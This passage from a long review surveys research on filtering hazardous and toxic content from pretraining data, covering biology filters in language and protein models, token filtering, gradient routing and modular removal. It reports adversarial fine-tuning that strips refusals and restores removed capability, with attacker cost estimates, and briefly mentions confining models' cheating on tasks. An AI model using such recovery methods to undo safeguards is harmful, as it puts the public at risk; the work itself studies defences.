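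Filtering therefore cut the model's above-chance performance by a third. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary natural science did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy.

The reduction of a third is 2.9 percentage points, because the unfiltered model scored barely above chance. Chen and colleagues say only that the model was medium-sized. The result shows that a filter can affect hazardous knowledge more than related harmless knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model with strong knowledge of the subject.

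The filter failed when the team added Sonnet as a second judge alongside the small classifier, even though Sonnet had been the best of all the classifiers on the generated texts. The resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think real web documents differ too much from the generated texts, and that a few written rules may not capture what counts as harmful. A classifier's $F_1$ on an artificial test set is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter. Chen and colleagues left open how easily someone could restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning.

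Anthropic did not end up relying on filtering its training data. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, explained in 2026 that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought that making broader filtering work would probably mean removing so much chemistry and biology that the models would be far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check requests and answers while the model is in use, because it can update them quickly when someone finds a way around them.

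Wei gave no figures, so his account is hard to compare with the published experiments. The *Deep Ignorance* team member mentioned above asked how thorough the filter had been, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, and whether it had tested the model on textbook questions or realistic tasks for agents. To avoid hindering science, he also proposed that a developer pretrain one filtered model, release it to most users, and give registered biologists a copy trained further on the removed text.

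Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of model each side has in mind. A company that can monitor every conversation with its model has to do so anyway, because users can supply dangerous facts in the prompt, so filtering the training data adds only a second layer of protection. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model once someone runs it on their own computer, so what it was trained on matters much more.

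### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, the larger of which, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters. In its one sentence on filtering, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company removed harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share of the mix.

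Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, access to specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it to get better at solving biology problems with the help of a web browser.

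The fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two performed about equally on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach that level either, and the company released the gpt-oss models.

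That conclusion is about the whole model, so it is only weak evidence about the filter. A model with a browser can look up what its training data lacked, which is the same gap that O'Brien and colleagues found. OpenAI also trained no unfiltered copy for comparison, and the run for gpt-oss-120b alone took 2.1 million hours of processor time.

Wallace and colleagues made a rougher comparison with o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. OpenAI hadn't halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the researchers expected it to do better in biology. After they trained both models in the same way to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss's biology results were about in line with its general ability. They concluded that reducing the data hadn't brought "easy wins". They also saw a possible benefit in that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

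The two models differ in more than their data, which limits the comparison. The comparison also tests halving some datasets, which is much milder than removing a subject. Half as many biology papers may still contain most facts several times. The finding doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect much protection from only reducing a subject's share of the training data.

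### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually know little about how developers filter harmful content from training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report runs to well over a hundred pages but has only one paragraph on filtering for safety. The company removed duplicates, personal data and material "not safe for work", and it plans to add detection of "individual harms" to its filters. The paragraph mentions no filter for biology and does not give the share of documents removed. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests, but that behaviour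 depends heavily on post-training, and fine-tuning has repeatedly undone such safeguards.

Reflection AI rates Beam's risk in biological weapons as "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss went beyond the open models already available. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it gives developers less reason to filter, because once one capable unfiltered model is public, filtering a competing model does little to reduce what attackers can get.

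### Models of genomes and proteins

Like open-weight language models, models trained directly on DNA or protein sequences could help someone design a pathogen, and the biologists who train them usually publish the parameters. The developers of Evo 2, a well-known genome model, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse of such models.

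Research on Evo 2 has cast doubt on this safeguard. Scale AI, working with Princeton University, SecureBio and others, developed a set of tests called BioRiskEval and reported that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. In a separate 2025 study, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded, and improved some of its hazardous abilities. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against, so nobody can say how much ability the filtering removed or how much of it the fine-tuning restored.

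Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 treats each amino acid as a token. Instead of predicting the next token, it fills in gaps. The researchers hide a set $M$ of positions in a protein, and the model predicts them from the rest, with the loss

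$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{the positions not in } M)$$

A model that has never seen a type of protein will usually have a higher loss on it.

The team built four filters of increasing breadth. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the data. The team trained every model for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

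At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 15% at a typical position ($e^{-0.161} \approx 0.85$). The narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102, nearly two-thirds as much, although the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many proteins. On non-viral proteins, the loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every model size.

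The researchers also tested how closely the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein matched laboratory measurements. Filtering lowered the rank correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters, but had no significant effect in models below 650 million, because unfiltered models improve faster on viral proteins as they grow. From the smallest to the largest size, a model trained without viral data improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered model on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

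In a third test, the team used a probe on the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. In the largest model, filtering lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, while precision on other proteins rose slightly. So filtering affected the model's internal representations as well as its predictions, though much of the information remained.

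The effect differed greatly between viruses, which these averages don't show. When the largest model was trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in its loss. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had the most skill to remove there. A filter that looks effective on average may therefore do little about a particular virus of concern. The team also had the resources for only one run per model, and its tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

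### The cost of restoring the protein models

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation recovery took for the group of viral proteins on which it was slowest. One exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The researchers calculated the dollar figure for the largest model, and the other dollar figures are based on the same price.

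| Parameters | Computation to match the unfiltered model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

Larger models needed more data to recover, although the team had expected them to need less. They improved faster with each step, but filtering had also put them further behind. Recovery slightly worsened the models' performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on those proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, an increase that would matter little to an attacker.

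Even fine-tuning on harmless data restored some of the ability that filtering had removed. After the largest filtered model was trained on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed well ahead.

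Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data. To avoid making misuse easier, they did not release their models, the removed data or the fine-tuning code.

### Why the two kinds of model seem to differ

The dollar cost of undoing data filtering differs much less between language models and protein models than the conclusions of the two main papers suggest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered language models as the most tamper-resistant yet, while Maiwald and colleagues say that filtered protein models are not durable. Maiwald and colleagues estimate from the computing time in *Deep Ignorance* that one full fine-tuning run there would cost about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the language model. O'Brien and colleagues say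 the model resisted for 10,000 steps, in which case a full recovery would cost more. Either way, the price of the computation would not stop a determined attacker. Much of the disagreement arises because O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with safeguards that fail after a few hundred steps, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with an attacker's budget.

Both teams point to the availability of data as a real difference between protein models and language models. Public databases contain most of the relevant protein sequences, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. They caution that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of data, and that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. The first caution fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument that good text on hazardous biology would be expensive to assemble. Such text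 isn't completely scarce, however, since the documents their filter removed came from the web, though mixed with a great deal of harmless biology.

The design of the two experiments may explain some of the rest, although neither team makes this argument. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models on the same viral proteins that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues used a separate collection of about 150 million tokens and trained on it twice. Their filter had removed 8.42% of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, or some 40 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. The attack supplied less than half a percent as much text as the filter had removed. The language models may have resisted the attack partly because it gave them so little to learn from, and a larger collection might have restored the lost capability.

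The two tests also measure different things. A protein model scores well if it has learned statistical patterns in proteins. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all others, so a model trained on filtered data has already learned many of those patterns. Answering a question about a particular virology experiment requires a specific fact, which general knowledge of English or even of biology may not supply. The results of fine-tuning on harmless data fit this explanation, since non-viral proteins improved performance on viral ones, while Wikipedia articles did not improve performance on hazardous biology. But the comparison is loose, because measurements of non-viral proteins are much closer to viral proteins than Wikipedia articles are to hazardous biology.

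Maiwald and colleagues think the rising cost of recovery might become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their data allow only a rough guess. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost rose about as fast as the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a protein model a hundred times larger would still cost less than $8,000. But the cost rose faster than that between 150 and 650 million parameters, so the true figure could be much higher.

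For now, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support to controlling the data. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the model got worse mainly at those families and did not make up the loss by learning from the others. An attacker who couldn't obtain the sequences for a family would probably have trouble restoring the model's skill with it. Keeping those sequences from attackers would require restricting data that is now mostly public.

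## Filtering single tokens and confining knowledge to removable parts

The biology filters for language models keep or discard whole documents, but text on an unwanted subject often takes up only part of one. In Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational web pages, their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine, so a document filter would remove as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also miss medical text on at least 59% of all pages, since only about 23% had no medical tokens.

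A model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They therefore built a filter that works on single tokens.

### Labelling and hiding tokens

Rathi and Radford defined their forget domain, medicine, mostly by the topics covered by three medical tests, such as symptoms, treatments, human physiology and viruses. They counted psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and most of biology as harmless.

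The researchers made the first labels using the 600 medical features they had picked out of a sparse autoencoder. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four standard deviations above the average. A neighbouring token then counted too if it activated any of the features at all, and the researchers repeated this step until it added no more tokens. The neighbour rule is meant to catch phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is medical by itself but the whole phrase teaches something about medicine.

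Rathi and Radford then used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that could label the full corpus with little compute. Whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may depend on the words after it, which an ordinary language model hasn't processed at that point. So they trained two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, and fitted a probe to the internal activity of both. The final version had 224 million parameters and an $F_1$ of 0.894, while a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812.

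A developer without a suitable autoencoder could use rougher labels. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents, then gave each token its document's label. A token classifier trained on these labels was a slightly worse filter but still effective.

They tried two ways of dealing with a flagged token. In loss masking, the token stays in the text but drops out of the loss. With $m_t$ equal to 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the quantity that training lowers becomes

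$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With masking, the model still reads the flagged token when it predicts later ones, but it is not trained to predict the flagged token itself. This keeps the text coherent, but the model may learn something about medical words by reading them. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder so that the model never reads it, which avoids that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

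To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and set the filters to remove 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering consistently reduced performance in biology less. On two sets of medical exam questions, models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on filtered data scored about as well as random guessing, with no noticeable drop in performance on subjects outside biology and medicine.

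In free-text answers to common health questions, for example, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the usual cause of botulism in adults, while the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, because lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than lowering it from 10 to 9. Researchers therefore convert losses into computation. Suppose a developer spends $C_f$ operations on training a model with filtered data, and the model reaches some loss on medical text. Let $C_b$ be the number of operations that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

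$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medicine for their largest model, trained with token removal. At that rate, a filtered model trained with $10^{21}$ operations would do about as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with $10^{21}/7{,}000 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{17}$. Document filtering gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. The slowdown grew with model size because filtered models improved more slowly on medical text than unfiltered ones.

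The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to rely on extending a curve well below the models used to draw it. To find $C_b$, the researchers trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted loss against computation. Their largest model took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and with 20 tokens per parameter. Dividing by 7,000 gives $6 \times 10^{16}$, but the smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, took about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

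Loss may also exaggerate how much knowledge is missing. A model that hasn't practiced producing medical words will give them very low probabilities, which raises the loss whatever else the model has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking directly affects the loss they measure, so they also used exam questions. The exam results leave little doubt that token filtering works on models of this size, but they don't establish a factor of 7,000.

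The knowledge was also harder to restore after filtering than after RMU, a post-training method similar to circuit breaking. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to match an unfiltered one. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as much, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much.

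### Teaching a model to refuse questions on a missing subject

Developers would still want a filtered model to decline dangerous questions instead of making up answers about bullying and botulism. This might be harder if the model can't recognise the subject, and experiments with toxic text, covered in the next section, have found something like that.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained on filtered documents refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

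Rathi and Radford's explanation is that, to refuse here, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different, because an insult may consist of words that the model has often read in harmless sentences. Their probes had already shown that filtered models still recognise medical text, but further probes on small models showed that token filtering made them much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse only some.

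### The cost of wrong labels

Token filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Starting to filter only after the first 40% of training also cut the slowdown by about a factor of ten, so a developer can't save effort by filtering only the midtraining data.

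Both results occur because a model can learn from any text the filter lets through. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed another approach in 2024, called gradient routing. The developer trains the model on the unwanted text but controls which parameters learn from it, then deletes those parameters.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The layers of a language model contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and hidden units, which process each token separately. Before training, the developer sets aside a few of each in every layer. In the larger of the two experiments, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ denotes the parameters of the set-aside part, and $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ denotes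 all the others.

The developer then sorts the corpus into three groups: text labelled as belonging to the forget domain, text that clearly does not belong to it, and everything else, which stays unlabelled. Each group gets its own kind of training:

| Text | Parameters used to predict the next token | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ |
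| Clearly outside the forget domain | Only $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ | Only $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Masking happens in the first row. For every batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. When the batch belongs to the forget domain, the developer sets the gradient to zero for $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ before making any change. With step size $\eta$, and in its simplest form, the update is

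$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

The second row trains the rest of the model to work without the set-aside part. When training ends, the developer sets every parameter in $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero, which removes whatever the model stored there.

Cloud and colleagues' original method blocked the gradient partway through the network, which also distorted the changes to other parameters. Shilov and colleagues compute the whole gradient normally and discard only the unwanted changes, which made training much more efficient. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the original method ended its run roughly where a model trained with a simple document filter had been after a fifth of its own.

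The unlabelled group should make the method tolerant of mistakes. If the set-aside part has already learned some Spanish from labelled text, it can help predict unlabelled Spanish sentences, so most of the further learning from them may happen there too. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption.

Shilov and colleagues tested the idea by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could leave a chosen share of the Spanish unlabelled. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, their method removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, and gave a better trade-off between removing Spanish and keeping English than a filter that missed 1%. The model became slightly worse at English, with a final loss about equal to what the imperfectly filtered model had reached after 80%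 of its training.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the removal step, it did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% as many. If a filter missed the same 144 million tokens, the model would learn from all of them. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although even the largest is tiny.

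### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In the harder test, with realistic labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article only one label, so articles with other labels still contained plenty of biology. The researchers compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

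Each result is reported as a compute penalty, the share of its computation that an unfiltered model could save and still match the filtered model's loss. A penalty of 95% means that 5% of the computation would have been enough, so filtering caused a 20-fold slowdown.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
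| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge. Its computing penalty on general subjects was 5%, though the researchers give 6% elsewhere. The filters had negative penalties on general subjects because leaving out biology text freed computation for training on more general text.

The middle column shows that gradient masking removed much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the weak filter did, while removing a few more points of biology. Shilov and colleagues respond that their method still does better when they compare models with equal loss on the related subjects. That is a fair comparison of the methods, but a developer who mainly wants to keep medicine would probably choose the weak filter.

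Fine-tuning restored the missing biology about as slowly after gradient masking as after filtering. The model trained with gradient masking caught up with the unfiltered model after 350 steps on a mixture that included 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as much as the original corpus contained. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, the weakly filtered model took 325, and the model treated with RMU took 50. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak when a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

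In principle, one training run could produce both a complete model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. But the complete model was poor at biology even before removal, with a penalty of 85%, because the tiny set-aside part had to learn the subject almost alone. When the researchers set aside more hidden units and let biology text change some shared parameters, the penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after it.

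### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It keeps a full-sized core and adds a small module to each layer for every subject that the developer may want to switch off. If $E_1$ is the core's block of hidden units and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

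$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. With four modules, the developer can choose between 16 combinations after a single training run.

On a batch of virology text, the model predicts with both its core and the virology module. Training always changes the module but changes the core only some of the time, half of the time in the main experiment. This is a compromise, because never changing the core on virology text gives the cleanest separation but loses the general benefit of that text, while always changing it leaves much of the virology in the core. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core works about equally well with modules on or off.

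The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of general text. The removable subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM performed about the same as separate models trained on filtered data, which took five training runs. This held for general text, the subjects left on and the subjects switched off.

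A simpler method, which trains a model on general text alone and then fine-tunes a small add-on for each subject, did almost as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because the add-ons interfered with one another and GRAM's modules did not.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtering removed a larger share of their ability on the excluded subjects and reduced it little on the others, and GRAM's results were similar. The researchers suspect that small models improve on virology papers mainly by learning English, which filtering doesn't remove, and that specialist knowledge matters more in larger models. The trend is useful evidence, but each method was run only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The largest GRAM model was also better than expected at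 virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. The researchers attribute this to changing how they combined gradients at that size without adjusting another setting to match.

They measure removal with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, the ratio for the removed topics was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering, so the models did as well on those topics as an unfiltered model about three-quarters of the way through its training. This is a slowdown of about 1.3 times, far below 7,000. A story about aliens consists mostly of ordinary English, so even a perfect filter would leave most of the skill in place. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on a body of specialised facts.

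GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when labels were missing. The researchers withheld half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as harmless, and its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled text, and its ratio was 0.60, with a small loss in performance on general text.

In this test, as in the one with Spanish, the missing labels were chosen at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that don't resemble the ones it catches, such as one that describes a hazardous method in unusual terms. A module trained on typical virology papers might not absorb the knowledge in such documents. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic because its errors came from an actual classifier.

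### What a fixed location does for interpretability

Token filtering makes the training data easier to inspect, because anyone can look at a page with the flagged tokens highlighted and see what the filter hid and where it made mistakes. Filtering doesn't make the model's remaining abilities easier to find.

Gradient routing lets researchers choose, before training begins, which removable part of a model will hold an ability. They then know where to look for it, and they can switch that part off and measure what changes. In an ordinary model, they have to search for the parameters or features behind an ability, and they can't be sure they have found them all.

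As Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's strength from zero to full, the model's ability on that module's subject rose to the level of an ordinary model, while its performance on general text stayed the same. Without a module, the tokens that became harder to predict were mostly a small number of specialist terms. Shilov and colleagues found that the loss instead rose moderately across many of the tokens in Wikipedia's biology articles. This suggests that their method had removed knowledge of the subject, not just suppressed a few words.

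Knowing where an ability is stored does not explain how it works. In the largest GRAM model, each subject's module has 351 million parameters, and researchers would still need probes or autoencoders to find out what the module represents. The ability is also not confined to the module, since the core learns from half of the specialist batches too.

Absorption has the weakest support, although the case for these methods under poor labelling depends on it. Shilov and colleagues compared the sizes of the gradients in their bilingual model. Spanish text changed the set-aside parameters much more than English text did, as the theory predicts. But the two languages changed the remaining parameters by similar amounts, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked. Roland and colleagues suggest that absorption likely explains GRAM's results, but they didn't test this directly. In *Gradient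 Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related method during post-training to confine cheating on tasks to a removable part, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak and did not find the same clear separation of gradients.

The pretraining experiments also measured only how well models predict text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation between modules would remain after post-training.

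## Toxic text and the clarity of a model's internal representations

Gradient routing makes an unwanted ability easier to find by fixing in advance which parameters will learn it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of data can have a similar effect. In their experiments, models trained on more toxic text (insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people) formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. Developers commonly filter out such text, and the drawbacks of filtering are part of the case against it.

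### What toxicity filters cost

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished web passages chosen to draw toxic continuations from language models. It became a popular test, and filtering the training data was an obvious way to improve a model's results.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the side effects. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. To find toxic documents they used Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1, and removed everything above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions. These are the results for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages:

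| Toxicity threshold | Documents kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising it, which matters if a model will be used to moderate a forum.

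Longpre and colleagues caution that the lower scores may simply come from less training data. Two other results make that less likely, at least for the milder filters. Removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores raised the average score by 1.7%, and removing the 9% that a different classifier rated lowest in quality raised it by 2.5%. A toxicity filter may remove useful material along with the insults. In one of the two corpora, books had far more profanity and sexual content than the average source but also scored high on quality.

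### How a rare concept loses its own direction

Li and colleagues start from superposition, the overlap between features in a model's internal activity. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, then

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them.

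The training loss suggests why rare concepts would be more entangled. Training pushes the directions of two common concepts apart because confusing them raises the loss often. Confusing a rare concept with a common one adds very little to the total loss, so training may leave their directions close together. If the developer adds text that contains the rare concept, this confusion raises the loss more, and the concept gets a more distinct direction. A probe can then detect the concept with fewer false alarms, and pushing the model's activity away from that direction does less damage to everything else.

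A simple example is a model with two dimensions and two features, football and toxicity. Football points along $(1, 0)$. If the corpus contained little toxic text, toxicity might point along $(0.8, 0.6)$, giving an entanglement of 0.8. With more toxic text, it might point along $(0.2, 0.98)$, giving an entanglement of 0.2. In both versions of the model, a harmless sentence about football has activity $(1, 0)$. To suppress toxicity, the developer subtracts the toxicity direction from that activity.

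| | Entanglement 0.8 | Entanglement 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity reading for the harmless sentence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Football reading before the subtraction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Football reading after the subtraction | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the entangled model, the probe scores the harmless sentence as almost fully toxic, and suppressing toxicity also removes most of the representation of football. A better probe could measure only the part of the toxicity direction at right angles to the football direction. But a fully toxic sentence would then score 0.6 instead of 1, so noise could obscure it more easily.

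Li and colleagues tested the link with frequency in a tiny transformer whose internal activity had only four dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three random generators with four features each, and let one generator supply less data than the other two. With $N = 12$ features in $M = 4$ dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The most entangled feature must score at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

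The common features had an entanglement score of about 0.8. The rare features scored higher, but their scores fell towards those of the common features as the researchers added data. In this experiment, extra data removed the rare features' disadvantage but didn't make them less entangled than the common ones.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a related pattern in full-sized models. They took 25 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country, and checked whether a simple linear formula could imitate the model's step from "France" to "Paris". Among other things, they tested whether they could use the formula to edit the model's activity so that it gave a different answer. Their success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the two terms appeared together in the training data. In a model with 7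 billion parameters, the formula worked reliably once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000.

This finding supports a connection between frequency and clear representations, but not the whole mechanism. Merullo and colleagues observed frequencies without changing them, and a relation can be linear even if its direction overlaps with other directions. They also studied only facts, not tone.

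### Models trained on 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters, using the design of Olmo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. They used C4 as the clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very few restrictions on posts, as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each.

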